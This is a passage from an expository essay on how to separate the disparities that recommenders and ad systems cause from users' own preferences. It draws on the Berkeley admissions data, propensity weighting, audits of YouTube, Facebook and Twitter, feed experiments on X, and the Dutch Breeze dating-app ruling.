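The women's 8 percent is their rate for the adverts that the site selected for them, and their rate for engineering adverts in general could be quite different. *Causal Collaborative Filtering* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction for recommenders as a whole. Most recommenders learn how people responded to items that happened to reach them, but an operator needs to know what would happen if the system deliberately showed an item.

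Suppose the site has 100 engineering adverts, half for local jobs and half for distant ones. Women apply to 12 percent of the local adverts they see and 4 percent of the distant ones, while men apply to 10 percent of both. An even mixture gives women the familiar 8 percent. Other mixtures change the split:

| Engineering adverts shown to each woman | Women's recorded rate | Exposure part | Choice part |
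|---|---|---|---|
| 20 local, 20 distant | 8% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 30 local, 10 distant | 10% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 10 local, 30 distant | 6% | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Women's tastes are the same in every row. In the second row, the site has picked adverts that suit them, which hides a real difference in preference. In the third, it has picked adverts that suit them poorly, which doubles the apparent difference. The operator could correct this by analysing local and distant adverts separately, but only if the log records where each job is.

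Earlier learning causes a different error. Women might have applied to 10 percent of the adverts if the site had not spent years showing them so few. In that case, the whole part of the gap attributed to choice is an induced preference, but this month's records would look the same whether or not it was induced.

### The Berkeley admissions

The best-known example of such a split comes from a university. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 35 percent of the 4,321 women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined the decisions by department in *Science* in 1975 and found no general pattern of bias against women. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* gives the breakdown for six departments, which shows why:

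| Department | Men who applied | Women who applied | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |

More than half of these men applied to A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7 percent of the women did. Teaching notes from the University of Pennsylvania give adjusted admission rates of 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women, calculated as if both had applied to the departments in the same proportions. Kitagawa's method gives a similar answer. It splits the overall gap in these six departments, 14.2 percentage points in the men's favour, into 17.7 points from department choice and −3.5 points from differences in admission rates within departments.

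The admissions committees could still have been biased. The usual reading assumes that nothing unrecorded affected both where people applied and whether they got in, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) drops that assumption. If the women who applied to department A were much better qualified than the men, for example, a fair committee might have admitted more than 82 percent of them.

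Fair committees also would not make the whole outcome fair. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) cites a passage from the original paper that retellings often leave out, in which Bickel and colleagues wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

Berkeley's applicants chose their departments, but the job site selected which adverts to show. An operator who copied the Berkeley analysis would compare only the rates per advert seen, 10 and 8 percent, and would miss the 1.8 points that the site produced.

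### Which paths are acceptable

Causal diagrams make this choice explicit by drawing each path through which gender can affect an outcome. A woman on the job site may send fewer engineering applications because she saw fewer adverts, because she is less interested, because she has no engineering degree, or because years of narrow exposure reduced her interest. A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when gender's influence changes along some of these paths and stays the same along the rest. If the average woman saw as many engineering adverts as the average man but still applied to 8 percent of them, she would send 4.8 applications instead of 3.2. The effect of the exposure path for the average woman is therefore 1.6 applications, which gives one of the alternative splits above a definite meaning.

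In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) designed a recommender meant to block only the unfair paths. They regard cultural taste as a fair influence, so a shop may recommend chopsticks to East Asian customers, but they count stereotypes and overexposure by earlier systems as unfair. They treat any influence as unfair unless something justifies it.

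The factors behind people's choices are mostly unmeasured, so the model assumes that one hidden variable can represent all the fair influences and another the indirect unfair ones. It learns to distinguish them partly from items that users reported as unfair. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such reports are extremely rare. The reports also seem more useful for detecting offensive suggestions than missing ones, because a woman can't report an engineering advert she never saw.

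People have to judge whether the path through engineering degrees is acceptable, because no model can determine this. A regulator might exclude the path from the measure of bias because the site didn't award the degrees, or include it because some of the jobs don't require one. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) points out that this choice can reverse the verdict, as it does at Berkeley.

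### Reweighting by the chance of exposure

When the site has shown some adverts more readily than others, the operator can correct for it by giving more weight to responses to the adverts that were less likely to appear. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought this method from medical and survey statistics to recommenders. It is the same correction that worked for police patrols:

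estimated rate = sum of (1 ÷ chance of exposure) over all applications ÷ number of adverts

The women who saw 30 of the 50 local adverts and 10 of the 50 distant ones had exposure chances of 0.6 and 0.2. On average, each sent 3.6 local and 0.4 distant applications, so the recorded rate was 4 applications from 40 adverts seen, or 10 percent. Dividing each type of application by its chance of exposure gives the correct rate of (3.6 ÷ 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 100, or 8 percent.

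In a test where they knew all the true film ratings, Schnabel and colleagues revealed about 5 percent of them, favouring high ratings as real users do. One set of predictions mistook some one-star films for five-star films and had an average error of 0.102. Another mistook some four-star films for five-star films and had an average error of 0.026. Estimating these errors from the revealed ratings without weights gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better, but adding weights gave the correct values.

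The method works only if every advert has some chance of being shown. Suppose the site shows each woman 40 of the 50 local adverts and never shows a distant one. She sends 4.8 applications on average, so the weighted estimate is (4.8 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 100, or 6 percent, although her rate for all the adverts is 8 percent. The missing 2 points are what the distant adverts would have contributed. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that this holds in general and that even unlimited data can't remove the error. A tiny chance of exposure avoids the error in principle, but if the chance is 1 in 1,000, a single application counts as 1,000 and the estimate becomes very unstable.

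An operator can leave out the unseen adverts or predict the response to them. Sachdeva and colleagues found it more practical, when choosing a new recommender, to consider only systems that rarely show what the old one never showed. None of these three options measures what women think of distant jobs.

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) instead reports a range. It estimates the part that the data cover and calculates the highest and lowest possible values for the rest. In the example, women's overall rate could be anywhere from 6 to 56 percent, because they might apply to none of the distant adverts or to all of them. The range narrows if similar adverts get similar responses. If the rate for distant adverts is within 10 points of the 12 percent for local ones, the overall rate is between 7 and 17 percent. That range still includes the men's 10 percent,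 so the operator can't tell which group likes engineering jobs more.

### Recovering preferences from ratings alone

Often nobody recorded exposure, and only the ratings remain. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to work out what users would have rated without a recommender, starting from this equation:

observed ratings = true ratings + the recommender's contribution

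They acknowledge that the problem has no solution without strong assumptions, and they make five. They assume that the recommender works by comparing items and learns from the ratings it has influenced, and that an average chance of acceptance can replace the unknown record of which suggestions each user followed. They also assume that the recommender roughly preserves each user's average rating and the overall size of each item's ratings, that its effect shrinks by a constant factor with each further step of the loop, and that its influence is weak enough for the total effect to stay finite.

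A standard technique then breaks the table of ratings into patterns, such as liking horror and disliking romance, each with a certain strength. Under the five assumptions, the loop keeps the patterns but makes them stronger:

observed strength = true strength ÷ (1 − α × true strength²)

Here α, between 0 and 1, reflects how readily users accept recommendations. If α is 1, a pattern with a true strength of 0.2 rises only to 0.21, but one of 0.6 rises to 0.94. Solving the equation backwards recovers the true strengths.

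Sinha and colleagues then scored real datasets by the share of ratings that seemed affected. The joke site Jester scored 4 to 5 percent, Netflix 27 percent and MovieLens 1M 30 percent. Two datasets from Salganik and colleagues' music market scored 11 percent and, where social influence was stronger, 15 percent.

These results support the method less than they appear to. Sinha and colleagues treat Jester as a site without a recommender, but its creators built it to demonstrate one. Sinha and colleagues also describe the first music dataset as having no download counts. But the two music datasets have 7,149 and 7,192 users, which add up to all 14,341 visitors in the two music experiments. Each dataset therefore probably covers one whole experiment, and most visitors to both experiments saw counts. The method may well detect stronger influence, but neither Jester nor the first music dataset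 shows what result it gives when there is no influence.

They also suggest that Netflix scored lower than MovieLens because its recommendations matched users' tastes better, but the score would also have been low if users had ignored the recommendations. The model treats "true" ratings as fixed, even though they include the influence of friends and advertising, so it can't detect an induced preference.

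### The dispute over Facebook's news feed

The most prominent attempt to separate ranking from choice came from Facebook's own researchers. In *Science* in 2015, Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic followed news stories through the feeds of 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. They measured how often people met stories favoured by the other political side:

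| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Share of opposing stories if random users had supplied the news | 45% | 40% |
| Share among stories that friends posted | 24% | 35% |
| Reduction due to ranking, relative to agreeing stories | 8% | 5% |
| Reduction due to users' clicks, relative to agreeing stories | 6% | 17% |

They concluded that individual choices limited exposure to opposing views more than the algorithm did. Their figures support this for conservatives, but for liberals the algorithm had a slightly larger effect.

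Critics responded within days. The communication scholar Eszter Hargittai objected that people who state their politics on Facebook are unlike other users. This limits how far the result applies but doesn't undermine the comparison for those users. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci stressed that people click far more on stories near the top of the feed, so ranking influences clicks too. Bakshy and colleagues had adjusted for position, but an adjustment can't show whether people would have clicked on stories ranked too low for them to see.

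Christian Sandvig, who also studies communication, argued that the two effects can't be separated at all, because the algorithm learns from clicks and users can click only on what it shows them. This goes a little too far, because the effect of ranking is well defined if the reference system is a feed of everything that friends posted, and the researchers had the records to measure it. The effect of users' choices is harder to measure. The study would understate it if ranking had already removed the opposing stories that each user was least likely to open, because the remaining stories would attract more clicks, as the well-chosen local adverts did. If years of ranking had made users less interested in opposing views, the study would overstate the role of choice. The researchers can't tell from the logs which error was larger.

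For liberals, the biggest drop came before ranking, in the choice of friends. Facebook also suggests friends, so its suggestions may have caused part of that drop. Lum and Lazovich found the same problem with newest-first feeds.

### What the logs can check

Logs can reveal some of these problems. An operator can compare the location, pay and page position of the adverts that men and women saw to find selective exposure on any feature the site recorded. The operator can also check the weights. The sum of 1 ÷ chance of exposure over everything shown should be close to the number of adverts available, a result that Schnabel and colleagues use to make their estimates more stable. In the example with 30 local and 10 distant adverts, the sum is 30 ÷ 0.6 + 10 ÷ 0.2 = 100, which matches the number available. When women saw no distant adverts, it was 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50, so half the adverts were missing.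 A correct total doesn't prove that each chance is right, because errors can cancel out.

Analysts can't use logs to rule out an unrecorded cause of both what people saw and what they chose. A woman who has decided to change careers may search for engineering jobs, which brings her more adverts, and also apply to more of them. If the log omits her searches, the adverts will seem to have caused the applications. Analysts can test the assumption that similar adverts get similar responses only on adverts that people saw. Logs also don't record what people's tastes would have been if they'd had a different history on the site.

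Random exposure solves the first of these problems. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) uses a small set of unbiased ratings to correct a much larger biased one, but notes that unbiased ratings are costly. Xu and colleagues say companies avoid large random trials because they would spoil the service for users. But the job site's question is narrow enough that it doesn't need a large trial. If the site showed one randomly chosen engineering advert to each of 3,200 men and 3,200 women, it would have about a four in five chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 8 percent. Someone who sees 100 adverts a month would have one of them chosen this way, in one month only.

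## Audits and platform experiments that hold preferences fixed

Experiments on a live platform can come much closer than logs to showing what the same people would have seen or chosen under a different system. Researchers can run automated accounts with identical histories, target two adverts at the same audience at the same time, or randomly assign real users to different feeds. These methods hold different parts of people's preferences fixed, which partly explains why their results disagree.

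### Bots that share a person's history

For years, critics have accused YouTube of steering viewers towards extreme political videos. Auditors usually test this kind of claim with a sock puppet, an automated account that poses as a user, follows a fixed rule and records what the site recommends. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), for example, describes bots that opened a random video in YouTube's news section during France's 2022 presidential campaign and then followed autoplay for four more.

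Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, report that earlier audits of this kind found ideologically biased recommendations. But they argue that these audits can't measure how much bias the recommender causes, because they don't record what a real viewer would have watched without the recommendations. If people who choose for themselves watch equally partisan videos, the recommender hasn't added any bias.

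To supply the missing comparison, they selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, collected between October 2021 and December 2022. They call the people with these histories focal users. Thirty-two focal users watched almost only centrist news, and the other 93 came from a group that watched a lot of far-right news. That group accounts for about 1 percent of viewing histories, so a random sample would have included hardly anyone from it.

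For each focal user, four bots logged in to separate accounts and watched the same 60 videos from the person's history, which gave YouTube the same evidence about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed recommendations: one always played the "up next" video at the top of the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, then subtracted:

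preference component = partisanship of the real user's videos − partisanship of the recommendation-following bot's videos

Zero is neutral and positive scores lean right. If the person's videos average 0.12 and those watched by the "up next" bot average 0.09, the preference component is the difference, 0.03.

The estimates were 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the random homepage videos. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, so the estimates range from about a fifth to three fifths of a standard deviation. All three are positive, which means people went on to watch more partisan videos than YouTube recommended to them. The regression behind these estimates also adjusts for earlier viewing, and each far-right video among the first 60 adds another 0.002 or 0.003. The difference was small for centrist users and largest for the heaviest viewers of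 far-right content. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube was pushing viewers further than they would go themselves. It is weaker evidence about what they would have watched without a recommender, because the focal users had recommendations too. Suppose a quarter of the suggested videos are far-right and a viewer clicks only on those. All of the viewer's videos would be far-right, compared with a quarter of the random bot's, and the formula would attribute the whole difference to preference. Yet without the suggestions, the viewer might never have found those videos.

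Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how quickly the recommendations adjust when someone's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations resembled a centrist user's. The homepage also became neutral on average but still showed a few far-right videos after 90. When the bots started with 120 far-right videos, the sidebar adjusted just as fast and the homepage more slowly. *PersonaAct* (2026) proposes a similar test for short-video apps, with simulated users whose pattern of likes and watch times reverses partway through.

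A person may keep a taste for years, even if a recommender drops it after 30 videos. If someone came to like far-right channels because YouTube suggested them in 2017, that liking would carry over into the 2021 records, and the formula would count it as the person's own. The bots can't test for this because they have no tastes that could change, and they compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm, and point out that nobody can recreate the older version. They also cite studies that followed real viewers for many months and found no average rise in viewing of radical content. Those studies make a continuing drift less likely, but they can't rule out tastes that formed before the records began.

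Auditors studying a gap between men and women also have to make the male and female bots behave the same way. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* points out that auditors usually give each type of sock puppet its own script. If a "male" account watches football and a "female" account watches cookery, a difference between their feeds could come from the declared gender or from the viewing. Zhang and Kuhn's fictitious job seekers avoided this problem because both members of each pair followed the same rule.

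### Two adverts for the same audience

Platforms decide who in an advertiser's target audience sees an advert by holding an auction each time they can show one. The auction takes account of the bids and each advert's predicted relevance to the viewer. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) showed that competition in these auctions can by itself skew delivery on Facebook. They ran identical adverts with different budgets, and the audience ranged from over 55 percent men at very low budgets to under 45 percent at high ones. This is probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women, so adverts with small budgets lose those auctions. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites the same explanation for an earlier campaign promoting science and technology jobs, which its designers meant to be neutral but which reached more men than women.

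Ali and colleagues removed this influence by running different adverts at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent men, and adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 percent women.

Men may be more interested in lumber work, so these results don't separate preference from delivery. Ali and colleagues came much closer to separating them by using pictures that they expected to appeal mainly to men or mainly to women. They made the pictures 98 percent transparent, so users saw a white square but Facebook's software could still read the image data. Every advert had the same headline, text and link. When the target audience was all US users, the adverts with hidden "male" pictures reached 58 percent men and those with hidden "female" pictures reached 44 percent. In smaller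 audiences that the researchers had compiled themselves, the figures were 43 and 39 percent.

The adverts all looked like white squares to viewers, so differences in viewers' interest in them can't explain the gap. The system produced the gap by predicting interest in pictures that nobody could see. It had presumably learned those predictions from how men and women responded to similar pictures in the past, so the experiment doesn't rule out reactions to earlier adverts as a cause.

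*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* also controls for qualifications by pairing similar jobs at employers with different proportions of women. The researchers advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's and Instacart, software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

Pairing solves a problem of missing information. An auditor can't see how many qualified women were online while an advert ran. But when two adverts run together for the same audience, that number is the same for both, and it cancels out:

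difference in delivery = women's share of one advert's audience − women's share of the other's

Suppose that 45 percent of the qualified people online are women. If both adverts reach audiences that are 45 percent women, the difference is zero. If one audience is 35 percent women and the other is 55 percent, the difference is 20 percentage points. The auditor gets the right answer in both cases without knowing the 45 percent figure.

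The subtraction also removes the effect of flaws in the target audience. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) uploaded lists with equal numbers of Black and White people to Meta. After Meta matched the names to real accounts, the audience was 57 percent White. An auditor who expected a single advert to reach equal numbers of each group would have mistaken this imbalance for skewed delivery.

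The subtraction can also remove the bias the auditor is looking for. If a platform showed all software jobs mainly to men, the adverts for Nvidia and Netflix would have equally skewed audiences, and the difference would be zero.

On Facebook, all nine tests in the job audit (three pairs of jobs, each with three audiences) showed a significant gender difference. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine did, and it barely passed the threshold, which can easily happen by chance in nine tries. But LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from location by targeting men in some North Carolina counties and women in others. LinkedIn also hid the location of many viewers. In the one set of LinkedIn tests with published counts, this left between 305 and 512 usable views per advert. With so few views, a real difference had to be about 9 to 11 percentage points for the tests to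 have a four in five chance of detecting it.

In that set, the share of women was 5 percentage points higher in Instacart's audience than in Domino's, almost the same in Netflix's and Nvidia's, and 6 points lower in the jeweller's than in the car dealer's. This doesn't look like a consistent skew towards each employer's existing staff, but the LinkedIn result shows only that no skew was found.

At first the researchers asked Facebook to find people likely to act on the advert, for example by applying. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gap shrank for all three types of job, but seven of the nine tests still showed a gap. So the search for likely applicants explains only part of the skew.

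Two jobs can require the same qualifications but interest men and women differently. If women prefer delivering groceries to delivering pizza, Facebook is predicting their interest correctly. Testing this would require showing both adverts to random samples of men and women and comparing how many apply. Only the platform can do that, because ordinary advertisers can't control who within their audience sees an advert.

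A later audit of colleges leaves the same gap in the evidence. For-profit colleges in the United States have historically aimed their recruitment at racial minorities, and 25 percent of their students are Black, compared with 14 percent at public colleges. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offer online degrees and aren't very selective. They placed adverts on Meta with plain pictures of a campus or logo. In all six tests, the share of Black users was 2 to 7 percentage points higher in the for-profit college's audience, and the difference was significant in five.

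When the researchers used pictures from the colleges' own adverts, the differences grew to between 9 and 13 points. They chose a picture of a Black person for each for-profit college and one of a White person for each public college, because those were typical of the colleges' advertising. The increase therefore reflects both the advertiser's choice of picture and Meta's response to it.

Imana and colleagues acknowledge that family ties or familiarity with a college's name could make an advert more relevant to some people. They tried to limit this by avoiding elite colleges and targeting people in a state unconnected with the colleges. But 79 percent of the students at Strayer University, one of the for-profit colleges, are Black, so Black users may still be more likely to know someone who studied there. Meta had introduced a correction system for housing, job and credit adverts after a legal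 settlement, but it didn't cover education adverts.

More recent work studies real campaigns. *Into the Unknown* finds that adverts offering resources to small-business owners went, in some contexts, disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled male. Google infers those labels, so mistakes in them would distort the measured skew.

### Twitter's unranked 1 percent

Random assignment removes the need to match people one by one, because large random groups have the same tastes on average. The 1 percent of Twitter users who had only ever had a newest-first feed were such a group, because Twitter chose them at random when it introduced ranking in 2016. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this holdout group with a random sample of the other users between April and August 2020. Their measure was:

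amplification = (share of ranked users who saw the tweets ÷ share of newest-first users who saw them) − 1

If 6 percent of the ranked group and 4 percent of the newest-first group see at least one tweet from a party, the amplification is 50 percent.

In six of seven countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, amplification was 167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals, and in Britain it was 176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour. The exception was Germany, where the difference was not significant. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

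However, when Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant link with party. Both results can be true because a party's politicians share some of their audience. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and ranking doubles every politician's reach from 100 users to 200. In the first party, both politicians reach the same people with or without ranking, so the party's reach also doubles, from 100 to 200. In the second, they reach the same 100 people without ranking but two separate sets of 200 with it, so the party's reach quadruples to 400 even though each politician's reach only doubled.

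Ranking caused the difference between the parties, since the two groups of users started with the same tastes on average. But users may still welcome a disparity that the system causes. The ranking might have favoured the right because more people enjoyed its tweets, and Huszár and colleagues suggest that the parties' different strategies on Twitter may partly explain the difference.

The holdout group also saw posts retweeted by users with ranked feeds. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found about 12,200 accounts in the newest-first feeds of a sample of Twitter users. The users didn't follow 4,800 of these accounts, which appeared because a retweet is shown under its original author's name. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) raises the same objection to feed experiments at Meta.

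Huszár and colleagues expect this leakage to make the two groups more alike, and so to make their figures understate the effect. For example, if 15 percent of ranked users see a party's tweets and 10 percent of an isolated group would have seen them, the true amplification is 50 percent. If retweets raise the second figure to 12 percent, the measured amplification falls to 25 percent. It seems likely that the figures are too low, though Huszár and colleagues don't claim to have proved it.

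### What people click on and what they say they want

Engagement ranking learns from revealed preferences, which a system infers from behaviour such as clicks and replies. Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two on Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then judged all of these tweets in random order.

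The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side than the newest-first tweets (by 0.24 standard deviations each), and they expressed more anger (by 0.47). Users wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06), but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so an operator who treats time spent as proof of preference would conclude that users want political content they say they would rather not see.

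*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, an earlier audit of the same network, found less extreme news sources in the ranked feed. The two findings are compatible because that audit looked at news sources, while Milli and colleagues asked readers to judge individual tweets.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues contrast this with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues that defined groups by race or religion, in which engagement ranking increased exposure to the user's own group and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. Ranking by stated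 preferences could therefore narrow one gap between groups and widen another.

The third feed roughly approximates what people would ask for, because it was drawn from only twenty tweets, about half of them selected by engagement ranking. Users may have wanted civil tweets from the other side that weren't in the pool.

### When the feed changes the user

The comparisons so far assume that people's tastes stay fixed during the experiment. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a week is long enough for exposure to change people. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified political posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards opponents.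 In one experiment, the extension moved these posts down, which cut people's exposure by 91 percent compared with a control group. In the other, it added such posts, which raised exposure by 23 percent.

People with less exposure ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and people with more exposure ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with margins of error that only just exclude zero, and nobody knows how long the effects lasted. But the two results are consistent, and neither experiment produced a significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, so an operator who tracked only engagement would have missed the shift. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) extends the method to five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, allowing comparison with several reference systems in one experiment.

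A longer study on X shows how much the feed users start with matters. Researchers who worked with Meta during the 2020 election replaced the ranked feed with a newest-first feed for some users of Facebook and Instagram, and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching ranking off might not reverse the effects of switching it on. In the summer of 2023, they paid active US users of X to use a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or newest-first, for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the newest-first feed beforehand and the rest the ranked one, so the researchers could test a switch in each direction.

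Among people who had been on the newest-first feed, those who switched to the ranked feed gave answers about policy and current events that were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than the answers of those who stayed. Among people who had been on the ranked feed, switching it off made no significant difference. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the parties.

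Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry partly to the accounts that people follow. Ranking showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. By the end, 11.7 percent of those who had switched to ranking followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who had stayed on newest first. In the small sample with feed data, a newest-first feed would have shown the people who had switched 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than it would have shown those who had stayed.

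Lum and Lazovich simulated this distorted baseline, and it appeared among real users after only seven weeks. An experiment that turns ranking off for long-time users can therefore show no effect even if ranking has influenced them considerably.

The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the groups, because Gauthier and colleagues assigned feeds at random only within groups that users had already sorted themselves into. People who choose a newest-first feed tend to be older and better educated, and they may also react differently to what they see. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they can't rule out a difference in personality, such as a stronger desire for control. The season could matter too. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* compares this experiment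 with a model in which the newest-first feed raises engagement in about a third of the months, the opposite of what happened on X that summer.

### What stays the same in each comparison

| Comparison | What is the same on both sides | What differs | What the comparison can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual bots | The first 60 videos | Whether a person or YouTube picks the next 60 | A person's own taste from one that YouTube helped to form |
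| Nearly invisible pictures | Budget, timing, target audience and everything that viewers see | Image data that only software can read | The platform's own errors from patterns in earlier users' behaviour |
| Adverts paired by qualification | Budget, timing, target audience and qualifications needed | The employer or college | Skewed delivery from real differences in interest |
| Twitter's holdout group | Average tastes in 2016 | Years of ranking | The effect of ranking from what leaks through retweets |
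| Milli and colleagues' survey | The user and the day | The rule that selects the tweets | Free choice of accounts from choices that ranking encouraged |
| Switching feeds on X | Average tastes and followed accounts within each starting group | Seven weeks of ranking | The effect of earlier exposure from the traits of people who choose each feed |

These differences make it risky to rank the platforms. The result that makes YouTube look harmless concerns the politics of videos, while the one that makes Facebook look worse concerns who sees a job advert. Only the comparison between Facebook and LinkedIn applied the same test to two companies, and LinkedIn supplied poorer data for it.

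The experiment on X also suggests how the operator of the invented job site could measure an induced preference. The operator would switch a random sample of existing users to random order and start a random sample of new users on it too. If the new users resemble the existing users as they were when they joined, any extra gap among the existing users estimates what the site's history has added. In the earlier example, where narrow exposure had lowered women's application rate to 5 percent, the gap would be 2.5 applications among existing users and 1 among new users, so the estimate would be 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 applications. The estimate will be wrong if the new users grew up with different ideas about engineering, or if they have already spent years on another job site that worked the same way.

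## Rulings on platforms that pass on their users' preferences

In four recent cases, one about a dating app and three about adverts on Meta's platforms, regulators and judges had to decide who was responsible for a gap. No one had yet run the experiments that would show how much of it came from users and how much from the platform. In each case, the company could say that its system only reflected what people liked or clicked on, as they were free to do. Much of the outcome then depended on who had to supply the missing evidence.

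### A dating app that reported itself

Breeze is a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 active users a month. When two people like each other's profiles, it arranges a date in person instead of opening a chat. It shows each user only a handful of profiles a day. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) point out in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* that this makes its ranking unusually powerful. Users of other apps can keep rejecting suggestions until they find someone they like.

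Some Breeze users complained in a survey that their suggestions lacked ethnic diversity. The company checked its dating app and found that it probably showed dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones. To explain this, Breeze assumed that many people prefer to date within their own ethnic group and that, because most of its users are light-skinned, dark-skinned users get fewer likes. It also assumed that the algorithm, which learns from likes and profile texts, favours the profiles with the best chance of a match. The algorithm had no access to photos, and Breeze didn't record ethnicity.

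Breeze took the problem to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which gives advisory opinions on discrimination. Breeze asked whether it could adjust the algorithm, and whether it could go further and raise dark-skinned users' chances of a match.

The Institute answered in September 2023 that users may choose their dates as they like, including by ethnicity, but that equality law applies to Breeze because it provides a service. Direct discrimination means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity or sex. The Institute ruled this out because the algorithm had no data on ethnicity. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and it is lawful only if the company can justify it. The Institute found indirect discrimination, for which Breeze had offered no justification,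 and concluded that Breeze was both allowed and required to prevent the effect.

The Institute accepted Breeze's assumptions without measuring anything. Studies of online dating in the United States and Europe support the first assumption, but de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius say that only a statistical analysis could establish that dark-skinned users were at a disadvantage. They also think that Breeze may not have broken the law, because the Institute didn't examine whether the company could have justified the effect.

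The missing measurement also affects the remedy. Dutch law sets limits on positive discrimination, meaning deliberate preference for a disadvantaged group. When Eindhoven University of Technology reserved all its academic vacancies for women, the Institute objected, and approved the policy only after the university restricted it to disciplines where fewer than 35 percent of the staff were women. The Institute said that Breeze's correction would not count as positive discrimination, because it would make dark-skinned users' position more equal without privileging them. That reasoning clearly covers removing whatever the algorithm adds to the gap, but less clearly covers offsetting the users' own preferences. Breeze can't separate the two without estimating the system-induced disparity.

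### Reproducing a preference or amplifying it

The Institute said that Breeze may not amplify its users' preferences. As de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note, it left open whether an app may reproduce them. The line between the two is harder to draw than it sounds. Suppose an app has equal numbers of light-skinned and dark-skinned users, and that viewers like 20 percent of the light-skinned profiles they see and 16 percent of the dark-skinned ones:

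| How often the app shows each profile | Times shown (light / dark) | Likes (light / dark) | Dark-skinned users' likes as a share of light-skinned users' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 100 / 100 | 20.0 / 16.0 | 80% |
| In proportion to how often viewers like it | 111 / 89 | 22.2 / 14.2 | 64% |
| In proportion to its total likes in the row above | 122 / 78 | 24.4 / 12.5 | 51% |

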